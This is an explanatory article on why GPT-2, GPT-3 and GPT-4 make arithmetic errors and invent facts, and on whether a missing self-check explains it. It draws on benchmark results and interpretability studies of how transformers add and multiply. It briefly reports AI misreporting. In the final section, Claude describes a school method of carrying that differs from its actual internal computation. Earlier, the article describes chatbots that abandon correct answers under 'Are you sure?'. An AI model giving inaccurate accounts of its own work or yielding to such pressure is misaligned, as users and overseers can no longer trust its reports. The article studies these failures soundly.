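# Arithmetic errors, invented facts and false claims about real people in GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and whether missing self-checking explains them

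## What are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and what would it mean for them to check themselves?

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. The American company OpenAI introduced them in 2019, 2020 and 2023. All three write fluent prose on almost any subject, but they also get sums wrong, invent facts and make false statements about real people. Their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones, so readers can't tell them apart by tone. OpenAI has remarked that GPT-4 does not take care to double-check its work, which could mean that one missing ability explains all three kinds of error. Whether it does depends a lot on how these programs write.

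### How a model writes a sentence

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a group of digits. Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by starting from single bytes and merging sequences that often occur together (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). A common word such as "dog" is one token, while a rare surname may take three or four.

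In training, the network receives a stretch of real text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. This is next-token prediction. It works for whole texts because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

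p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of a token given only the tokens before it, and nothing in the formula represents truth. If a falsehood is common on the web, a network that gives it a high probability is doing well at its task.

Suppose the model is given the opening "The capital of Australia is". In one forward pass, the five tokens go through the network's layers once (the largest GPT-2 has 48), and the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Say "Canberra" gets 55 per cent, "Sydney" gets 30, and the other tokens share the rest. A simple routine outside the network then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. For the samples in *Better language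 models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI restricted the draw to a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Another common setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens.

Suppose the draw gives "Sydney". The program adds it to the text and runs a second forward pass, this time on six tokens. The next token might be a comma, followed by "a" and "city", and a few passes later the sentence reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a city of five million people." The later passes used the wrong word as part of the text to continue, and produced a continuation that fits it. The program kept the token it drew and discarded the list in which "Canberra" had ranked higher.

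No step in this loop scores "Sydney" again or deletes it. But every later pass reads the earlier tokens, so the network could follow "Sydney" with "or rather Canberra" if training had made that continuation probable. (Published text probably contains few reversals of this sort, since most writers correct the draft before anyone else sees it.) The network could also check a word inside a forward pass, before any token comes out. The procedure therefore allows checking without requiring it, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network does any.

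A network with only this training is a base model. It continues documents, so if given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used for GPT-4, people judge the model's answers, and further training changes the model's probabilities to favor the kind of answer they prefer, without changing the loop.

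How much post-training changes a model's performance depends on the task. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and concluded that the exam skills came mainly from the first stage of training. On TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with appealing wrong answers, the base model was only slightly better than OpenAI's previous model, but it improved much more after post-training. A model can apparently contain more knowledge than its answers show before post-training, which gives some support to the idea that something other than knowledge is missing.

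### The three models, and which of them still run

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 was trained on text from about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved. People typed an opening and the model continued it. OpenAI warned that getting a good sample took a few tries. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, only about half the samples were reasonable. Users who wanted a good page therefore had to check the samples themselves and discard the bad ones.

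*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and came with smaller versions that went down to 125 million. GPT-3 was still a completer, but the paper showed how much a user could do with completion. The researchers put the task into the text, usually as 10 to 100 worked examples followed by an unfinished one, and the model completed it without any change to its parameters. It handled a sum or a quiz question as it did any other text, by continuing it. Outside developers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, an interface that let their software send text to the model on the company's machines.

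The general public began using these models through ChatGPT in late 2022. It ran on GPT-3.5, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on example answers and human feedback, according to the survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023). GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, came out on 14 March 2023, and people used it through both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI withheld its size, citing competition and safety. Human judges preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 per cent of 5,214 prompts from users. People who ask a chatbot a question expect an answer, and are much less likely than earlier users to generate five and compare them.

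Of the three, only GPT-2 is still freely usable in December 2026. OpenAI published its weights (the trained parameters) in stages during 2019, and anyone can run a copy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 existed only on OpenAI's machines. The original GPT-3 models went out of service on 4 January 2024, as scheduled in OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 28 September 2026 for two replacement completion models, davinci-002 and babbage-002. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email that a user posted on the company's developer forum, gave 23 October 2026 for the remaining versions of GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI carried out this last shutdown.

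Despite its name, GPT-4o is a different model from GPT-4. It left ChatGPT in February 2026, and OpenAI plans to keep it on the API until 14 January 2027. OpenAI also offers some developers dedicated capacity after it shuts a model down, so a private GPT-4 may still be running. Everyone else can no longer run new experiments on GPT-3 or GPT-4, so evidence for or against a missing check has to come from existing tests, from GPT-2, and from newer models whose internals researchers can inspect.

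### What double-checking would consist of

In the limitations section of the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong, "not taking care to double-check work when it's likely to make a mistake". The company described no experiment behind this statement. The wording suggests that GPT-4 could check its work but doesn't. It also assumes that something distinguishes likely mistakes from other answers. OpenAI gave some support for this assumption in the next sentence, reporting that the base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, though less so after post-training.

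"Double-checking" has three parts: a signal that an answer is wrong, consulting that signal, and doing something about the answer. Suppose a pupil adds 47 and 38 but forgets to carry the one and writes 75. Nearly fifty plus nearly forty should come to more than that, so the fact that 75 looks low is a signal that the answer is wrong. The pupil may consult the signal, by paying attention to it, or go straight on to the next question. After consulting it, the pupil still has to work out the sum again, put a question mark beside the answer, or leave the line blank.

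A language model can fall short at any of these points. The signal would be a pattern in its internal activity or output probabilities that differs between right and wrong answers. Researchers might be able to detect this pattern even if it doesn't affect what the model writes. Consulting the signal would mean that it does affect what the model writes. Changing the answer would mean correcting it, hedging it, or replacing it with "I don't know". Self-checking requires all of these. A chatbot that apologises and switches its answer whenever a user types "Are you sure?" has changed the answer without checking anything, and it will give up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

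### Why "confabulation"

Developers usually call invented facts "hallucinations", but a number of writers would prefer "confabulation", a term from neurology and psychiatry. A patient who confabulates produces false memories without knowing that they are false or meaning to deceive anyone. Henry, a patient in *Stranger than Fiction*, has damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly says that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, when the truth is thirty years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says he adopted them, which is also false. The second false answer supports the first, much as the population of five million supported the answer "Sydney".

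Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word "hallucination" because it means perceiving something that isn't there, and language models have no sensory experience. They say the models make things up instead. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) adds that the errors don't come from misperceiving the user's prompt. Smith and colleagues concede that "hallucination" is better known and more vivid, but the US standards agency NIST still chose "confabulation". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the term for erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence, and describes it as a natural result of the way these models work, including next-token prediction.

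The term "confabulation" is also borrowed from medicine, along with a theory of its cause. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a function of the human mind that works like an editor, comparing what memory delivers with earlier memories, what the person has already said, and the task at hand. When this function fails, people give unchecked answers. This is nearly the same explanation as missing self-checking in the models, but applied to people. However, de Boer and colleagues see the similarity between patients and programs in their behaviour, and consider the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different.

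Even in patients, explaining confabulation as a memory gap plus a failure to check what fills it may be too simple. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites studies against the gap-filling theory, in which people who confabulate about their own lives often say "I don't know" normally when asked who was president of Mexico in 1975. The word "confabulation" describes the models' behavior well, but it is not evidence about the cause.

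Writers also define "confabulation" differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib names the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. The wider sense, a false statement made up to fill a gap and presented as fact, is more useful for comparing three generations of models. Even this sense excludes a common misconception that a model repeats from its training text, since de Boer and colleagues consider the model in that case simply misinformed.

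### Three predictions

The missing-check account, then, is the view that arithmetic errors, confabulation and false claims about people share one cause, the lack of self-checking. Put that generally, it is hard to test. It becomes testable once it commits itself on what a model contains, what the model does with it, and what would help:

1. When the model gives a wrong answer, it holds enough information to catch the error.
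2. It does not use that information in answering.
3. Adding a check removes the error.

The first prediction fails if the model has no internal signal that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. If a person's date of birth never appeared in the training text, the model may have no way to detect a false date, though it might still detect that the person is unfamiliar, which would be enough for it to decline to answer. The second prediction fails if the model already uses the signal but still makes errors, because the signal is weak or something else outweighs it.

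The third prediction needs the most care, because "a check" can mean different things. If a model finds its mistake when a user just asks it to look again, then it already had the information and lacked only the check. If the mistake goes away only once the model has a calculator or a search engine, the tool may have supplied knowledge or skill that the model never had, so the result is weak evidence that a missing check was the problem. Even when a check removes a mistake, that doesn't prove that the lack of a check caused it, just as a spell-checker corrects the errors of people who can't spell as well as those of people who type too fast.

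The predictions also have to hold for arithmetic errors, invented facts and false claims about people. If they held only for arithmetic errors, the missing check would explain only those, and rival accounts that give each kind of error a separate cause would be stronger.

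## Which sums did each model get wrong?

Arithmetic errors are the easiest of the three kinds to measure, because each sum has one right answer and a short program can generate thousands of new sums. Researchers have mostly asked the models for the answer without any working. Even without working, a long answer takes several forward passes, but the model has to produce the leading digits first.

### GPT-2

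There is little evidence on GPT-2's arithmetic, and the most useful figures come from a copy that was fine-tuned, or trained further, on sums. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition*, Muffo, Cocco and Bertino (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, which has about 117 million parameters. For addition, they used 12,000 lines such as "Compute 1201 plus 1302. Final result = 2503", with 3,000 for each length from two to five digits. They then tested the model on the problems OpenAI had written for GPT-3, having excluded from the training lines any pair of numbers that appeared in the test.

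The fine-tuned model got 53.35 per cent of the two-digit additions right and 5.6 per cent of the three-digit ones. It solved one of the 2,000 four-digit problems and none of the five-digit problems. Subtraction went worse at every length where the model scored more than a stray hit. For multiplication, Muffo and colleagues drew 3,000 training pairs from the 10,000 possible pairs of numbers below 100, so the model had practised on a large share of all the problems that could come up. It still got only 5.25 per cent of the test products right. (The same network added far better after training to write out the units, tens and hundreds first.)

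GPT-2 without this practice was presumably no better. Brown and colleagues gave the same tests to smaller versions of GPT-3, whose results suggest how the largest GPT-2 would have done. The version with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2, got 4.5 per cent of two-digit additions and 2.85 per cent of two-digit products right, even with 50 worked examples in its prompt. The comparison is only approximate because this model was trained on different text from GPT-2.

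More training on sums did not reliably help. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues trained a network with GPT-2 XL's design from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to four digits. They gave each digit its own token, in case the usual grouping of digits caused the errors, but the network still failed on three-digit by three-digit test problems. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), GPT-2 Medium, trained to answer directly, got 2 per cent of five-digit by five-digit products right. A different training method, using a teacher model's worked steps, raised that to 96 per cent with no steps in the output. The low scores therefore don't show the limit of what a network of this size can compute.

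### GPT-3's ten tests

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 much more thoroughly, on ten kinds of arithmetic problem with 2,000 random examples of each. Eight kinds were addition or subtraction of numbers with two to five digits, one was two-digit multiplication, and one combined three single-digit numbers, as in 6+(4*8). Each problem was a question such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and only the exact answer counted as correct. The numbers ran from zero upwards, so about a tenth of those in the "five-digit" problems had fewer than five digits.

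The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right. GPT-3 was given 50 worked examples before each question and no extra training, while GPT-2 Small had been fine-tuned on sums.

| Problem | GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned (Muffo and colleagues) | GPT-3, 50 examples (Brown and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 53.35 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 22.3 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 5.6 | 80.4 |
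| Three-digit subtraction | 1.6 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.05 | 25.5 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 0.05 | 26.8 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 5.25 | 29.2 |
| Three single-digit numbers combined | not tested | 21.3 |

GPT-3 got nearly four in five of the problems in the last row wrong, which is surprising because it made no mistakes on two-digit addition. Solving 6+(4*8) requires multiplying 4 by 8 to get 32, then adding 6 and 32. The 32 appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the network would have to work it out and use it without writing it down.

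Some of GPT-3's errors probably arose because the prompt didn't show what kind of answer should follow. With no worked examples, it got 76.9 per cent of two-digit additions right, but with one it got 99.6 per cent right, and a single solved sum can hardly teach addition. Even with fifty examples, it got only 25.5 per cent of four-digit additions right, up from 14 per cent with one and 4 per cent with none. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right, and less than a tenth of everything else.

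Brown and colleagues also examined GPT-3's wrong answers and found that it had often failed to carry a "1". In one of their sample questions, 556 plus 497, dropping the carry from the units column would give 1043 instead of 1053. They took such errors as a sign that GPT-3 was computing its answers, since a model reciting a memorised table would not be expected to make them. To check for memorisation, they searched the training text for the three-digit problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed sums laid out in columns, but memorised answers are still very unlikely to account for a score of 80 per cent.

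### 12345678 + 8765432

Memory may have played a larger part with longer numbers. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) mainly studied the language model BART, but also tried some sums on GPT-3. It correctly answered 99999999 for 12345678 + 87654321. When they removed the last digit of the second number and asked for 12345678 + 8765432, GPT-3 again answered 99999999. The correct answer is 21111110.

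Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-3 cannot calculate and instead reproduces examples from its training text. The sum with 87654321 has probably appeared on the web many times, and the sum with 8765432 much less often.

However, the two sums also differ in difficulty. In 12345678 + 87654321 every column adds up to nine, so nothing carries. In 12345678 + 8765432 the units give 8 + 2 = 10, which carries 1 into the tens, where 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 carries again. This continues up to the leftmost column, for seven carries in a row. GPT-3 was known to drop carries, but if it had dropped all seven, it would have written 10000000. Nothing in the ordinary procedure for addition leads to 99999999, so Wang and colleagues are probably right that this answer came from memory.

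Their broader claim, that GPT-3 cannot calculate at all, doesn't fit the three-digit results. They also reported that GPT-3 made no errors on sums up to 1,000, but they didn't say how many they tried, and it may have been only a few. Brown and colleagues found that it got about one in five three-digit additions wrong. Most likely, GPT-3 computed short sums with some errors, and on long ones could produce a familiar string of digits instead.

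A rough estimate would have exposed the mistake, because 12 million plus 9 million is about 21 million and GPT-3's answer was almost 100 million.

### GPT-4

GPT-4 could add long numbers but not multiply them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues built a test of 401 arithmetic expressions for *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023). They tested GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website on 16 March 2023, two days after its release, with a prompt that began "You are an accurate calculator". Because OpenAI limited the number of requests, they gave GPT-4 only the groups of problems in which GPT-3.5 had made mistakes.

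In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 99 per cent on addition and subtraction, including numbers up to a trillion, and 67 per cent on multiplication. It got every product of integers below 100 and of decimals below 10 right, but all 25 products of integers up to 100,000 wrong. Text-davinci-003, a late, post-trained version of GPT-3, scored 83 per cent on addition and subtraction and 59 per cent on multiplication, and GPT-3.5 scored 97 and 65. Long multiplication hardly improved from one model to the next.

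Dziri and colleagues tested sizes between these extremes, with 500 problems per model and no template for written steps. On three-digit by three-digit multiplication, GPT-4 got 59 per cent right and GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent. On larger problems accuracy fell to nearly zero, and adding solved examples to the prompt made little difference. They used sampling, so the models may have missed a few problems by chance even though the network ranked the right answer first, but this can't explain scores near zero.

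### What the wrong answers look like

In all three models, accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer. Only a small part of the fall comes from longer answers having more digits to get wrong. If GPT-3 got each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it would get all n digits right with probability pⁿ. Its 80.4 per cent accuracy on three-digit addition implies a p of about 0.93, which predicts about 70 per cent (0.93⁵) on five-digit addition. Its actual accuracy there was 9.3 per cent, so each digit must have become less reliable as the numbers grew.

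*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier findings that accuracy drops as carries accumulate, and that a small change in the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one even with no randomness in the choice of tokens. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned text-davinci-003 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but still did badly on larger ones.

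The models' wrong answers were usually still numbers. Yuan and colleagues found that 3 per cent of text-davinci-003's replies contained no number, compared with half a per cent of GPT-3.5's and none of GPT-4's. GPT-4 therefore gave a number even for the 25 long products it always got wrong, where "I don't know" would have been better.

The wrong answers were often close to the right ones. Asked for 71786 × 21638, GPT-3.5 gave 1,551,402,068. The true product is 1,553,305,468, so the answer was about 0.1 per cent too low, and its first three and last two digits were correct. Yuan and colleagues saw similar errors from GPT-4.

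Dziri and colleagues offered an explanation for why the ends come out right. They measured how much a few digits of the question reveal about one digit of the answer:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the product, X is one or more digits of the numbers being multiplied, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A value of 1 means that X determines Y, and 0 means that X gives no information about Y. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, so they score 1. For example, 71786 × 21638 must end in 8 because 6 × 8 = 48. The first digits of the two numbers score about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. For the digits next to the ends of the product, the best pair of input digits scores about 0.1, and for the middle digits of a long product, every pair scores below 0.01. A network can therefore get the first and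 last digits right from a few digits of the two numbers, but it needs nearly the whole calculation to get the middle digits right. In tests, the models got the first and last digits right far more often than the full answer.

Near misses are hard to catch, which matters for the claim that missing self-checking explains these errors. GPT-3.5's wrong product passes a rough estimate and ends in the correct digit. An old check called casting out nines does catch the error. It adds up the digits of each number repeatedly until a single digit is left. 71786 and 21638 both reduce to 2, so their product must reduce to 4, but GPT-3.5's answer reduces to 5. GPT-3's 99999999 could have been rejected on size alone, but catching errors like GPT-3.5's takes a second calculation, which the model must also get right.

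### Sums without steps in 2025 and 2026

Newer models usually write a long chain of thought before answering, or use a calculator, but researchers can often turn both off. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested seven models from 2025 with the chain of thought off or at its lowest setting. The problems were hard, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, many of them decimals or negative. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76.6 per cent of additions and subtractions exactly right but only 14.2 per cent of multiplications. It used about 21 tokens per reply, which leaves little room for anything except the answer. The other models got between 13.6 and 23.2 per cent of multiplications right. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out a hidden calculator in the companies' systems, so they treat the commercial models' scores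 as upper bounds.

GPT-5's wrong products also tended to begin with correct digits. Kreitner and colleagues measured roughly what share of an answer's 15 digits came before the first error, and GPT-5 averaged 30.9 per cent on multiplication, or between four and five digits. That average counts exact answers as 100 per cent, so the wrong products must have averaged fewer correct leading digits, about three.

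Some models now rarely fail on shorter numbers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent of four-digit by four-digit multiplications right without writing out any steps, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got only 65.7 per cent and GPT-5.2 only 33.2 per cent. The best models wrote no check before answering, so they had either become better at multiplying or begun to check their results inside the forward passes, and we can't tell which from accuracy scores alone.

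## How does a transformer add and multiply, and where does it slip?

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are all transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part copies information from one token's position to another, for example from the numbers in a sum to the equals sign after them. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. Neither part is built specifically for arithmetic, so any method a model has for adding comes from training on text, and it has to work on numbers in the form the model receives them.

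### How numbers become tokens

OpenAI built GPT-3's vocabulary from common strings, as it had GPT-2's, so some three-digit numbers got their own token and neighbouring numbers did not. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokenizer also split four-digit numbers in several ways. The network therefore couldn't rely on the hundreds digit being in the same place within a token in every number.

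For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every string of one, two or three digits its own token and cut longer numbers into threes from the left. This made the cuts regular but created a new problem, because the tokens in an answer may not line up with those in the question. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the numbers being added are split into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and the answer into 118|315|36. The first token of each number being added counts ten-thousands, but the first token of the answer counts hundred-thousands. People avoid this by grouping digits from the right, as in 8,302,080.

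Singh and Strouse added commas to the numbers, which forced the models to group digits from the right. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9. In GPT-3.5, other separators such as # worked about as well as commas, while extra spaces that left the grouping unchanged did not help. The gain therefore came from the grouping, not from the familiar look of commas or the extra forward passes.

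When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5's errors followed a pattern. If the answer had more digits than either number being added, the model got only 8.25 per cent of sums right. In almost all the sums it got wrong, the first three digits were right but the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. On other problems, most errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. The total number of carries in a sum made no clear difference. GPT-3.5 seems to have handled carries within a token well but sometimes missed carries between tokens.

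Developers still disagree about how best to split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models give each digit its own token, while OpenAI's recent open models and Meta's newer Llama models have tokens for up to three digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that splits numbers from the right, a choice its developers based on Singh and Strouse's results.

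### Writing from the left, carrying from the right

Pupils add from right to left because carries move that way. Language models normally write the answer from left to right, so they have to commit to the first digit before writing any of the columns that might change it. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4445 + 5555 is 10000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer.

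A network can usually work out a carry by looking one column ahead. If the next column adds up to 10 or more, it sends a carry, and if it adds up to 8 or less, it can't. If it adds up to 9, the carry depends on the column after that. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so looking one column ahead is enough nine times out of ten. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research suggesting that models do something like this, working out only one digit beyond the one they are about to write. This is enough for most sums, but not for those in which a carry travels through several columns.

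Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked more closely at how carries go wrong. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, sums of three ten-digit numbers, in which each carry can be 0, 1 or 2. Inside the network, the total of each column was mostly right. The carry coming into the column was less reliable, because the network seemed to estimate it as a continuous quantity and then round down. Wen and colleagues call this quantity the carry potential:

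Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. In 172 + 163 + 164, the potential is 1.9 + 0.09 = 1.99. The carry is again 1, but slightly overestimating the potential would make it 2, and the answer would begin with 5 instead of 4.

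Wen and colleagues' model adds random noise to the potential, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted Qwen's errors best. With that much noise, a potential of 1.99 would give a wrong carry about 42 per cent of the time, and a potential of 1.51 almost never would. Qwen's actual off-by-one errors clustered around whole-number potentials, as predicted, although the fit was not perfect.

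### The first and last digits of 592 × 392

Multiplication has larger carries than addition, and more digits feed into each column. The product 592 × 392 = 232,064 comes out as follows, working from the right:

| Column | Products of digits | Total | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tens | 9×2 + 2×9 | 36 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 5×2 + 9×9 + 2×3 | 97 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
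| Thousands | 5×9 + 9×3 | 72 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Ten-thousands | 5×3 | 15 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Hundred-thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

This method gets the last digit from 2 × 2 alone and reaches the first digit after all the others, so a model that multiplied this way should find the last digit easiest. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found the opposite in two versions of Meta's Llama 2, which reads and writes one digit per token. They ran each version 100 times, randomly switching off about a tenth of the network's units each time, and measured the model's confidence in a digit by the share of runs that produced it. Both versions confidently gave 2 as the first digit. Only about 20 per cent of runs gave 4 as the sixth and last digit, and the most common output there was the marker that ends the text.

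A model can often find the first digit of a product by rounding. For example, 597 × 403 rounds to 600 × 400, which is 240,000, and the exact answer, 240,591, also begins with 2. Gambardella and colleagues think the network probably does something like this, but they did not examine its internals to confirm it. Rounding can fail when the product is close to a number where the first digit changes. 316 × 316 is 99,856 and 317 × 317 is 100,489, but both round to 300 × 300, which is 90,000.

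The last digit is easy to calculate, but the model has to write five other digits first and not stop there. Both worked examples in the prompt had five-digit answers, 52392 and 70228, which may have led the model to stop after five digits. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gambardella and colleagues saw the same pattern with other problems and with examples of matching size. On five-digit by five-digit products, the larger Llama 2 gave the correct first digit an average confidence of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13.

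They then supplied the first five digits of 232,064. Confidence in the final 4 doubled in the smaller model and more than tripled in the larger one. This is odd, because the product ends in 4 whatever the other digits are. Gambardella and colleagues infer that the network's internal state differs after right and wrong digits. They suggest that, after a mistake, the model may keep producing a wrong answer because it is continuing text that already contains the mistake. But supplying the digits also fixed the last digit's position, while the model's own attempts could vary in length. Supplying five wrong digits would have helped to separate these explanations, but they did not report such a test.

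### What researchers found inside the models

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-3 or GPT-4, so the evidence on what happens inside comes from other models. The main method is to run a network on one sum, save its internal activity, and paste part of that activity into a run on a different sum. If the answer changes, that part of the network plays a role in computing the answer.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this method on Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They describe Llama 3 8B in most detail, using the example 226 − 68 = 158. A few attention components copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons in each layer (1.5 per cent) are enough.

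Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of certain answers, and the network gives the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", to distinguish it from a memorised table of sums and from the method taught in school. When they switched off all the neurons for one kind of pattern, accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points.

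The sums the model got wrong matched more of these patterns on average than the ones it got right, though the researchers had expected it to fail on sums that matched too few. On the failed sums, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. This kind of error has no single faulty step that a check could find.

Baeumel and colleagues found more order than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which can write a three-digit number as one token, they identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activity with its activity on 261 + 512 = 773. This was meant to change only the last digit, giving 573, and the model gave the intended answer in about half of such tests. Google's Gemma 2, which writes one digit at a time, had a large group of neurons for the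 digit it was about to write and a smaller one for the next.

The groups did not seem to handle carries. When Baeumel and colleagues pasted in the units group's activity from a sum with a carry, the units digit of the answer usually changed, but the tens digit did not go up by 1. Another part of the network probably passes carries along, which would fit the finding that Qwen3-4B computes column totals accurately but handles carries unreliably.

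The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that activates for results between 900 and 999 could belong to the hundreds group, and one that activates for even results could belong to the units group. Baeumel and colleagues found examples of both, but only in a small, informal survey. Their groups are also much larger, averaging about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer they studied in Llama 3 8B, compared with Nikankin and colleagues' 1.5 per cent.

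A model may use different methods for different additions. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) found in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* that the small model Gemma-2-2b relied on substantially different components for four-digit and eight-digit sums. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, although the order doesn't affect the answer.

### Numbers as waves, and two paths in Claude

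Some networks appear to represent numbers as points on a circle. On a clock face with ten hours, the digit 6 is six-tenths of a turn from the top and 9 is nine-tenths. Adding the two turns takes the hand once round and on to 5, the last digit of 15. The coordinates of a digit n are cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10), which is why researchers speak of waves. The clock gives the last digit but loses the carry, because 5 and 15 are at the same point. Stretching the circle into a helix, with height representing size, separates them. Baeumel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who proposed that language models represent numbers on helices and add them by a clock method.

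In a 2025 study published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths running in parallel. One combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get an estimate of "near 92". The other handled only the last digits, using a memorised rule that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and Claude answered 95.

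The researchers also found Claude using the rule for 6 and 9 in text that contained no written sum. In a reference to the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicted the year 1995 from the volume number, 36, and features related to the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the rule with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the rule had helped produce the answer.

Claude needed both paths to get a single answer, so they did not check each other, although two paths could in principle. If the rough path had given 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and neither path would have revealed the error.

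When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school. The researchers found a different method in the network. Claude had learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do them. So a model's statement that it has checked a sum is weak evidence that it did.

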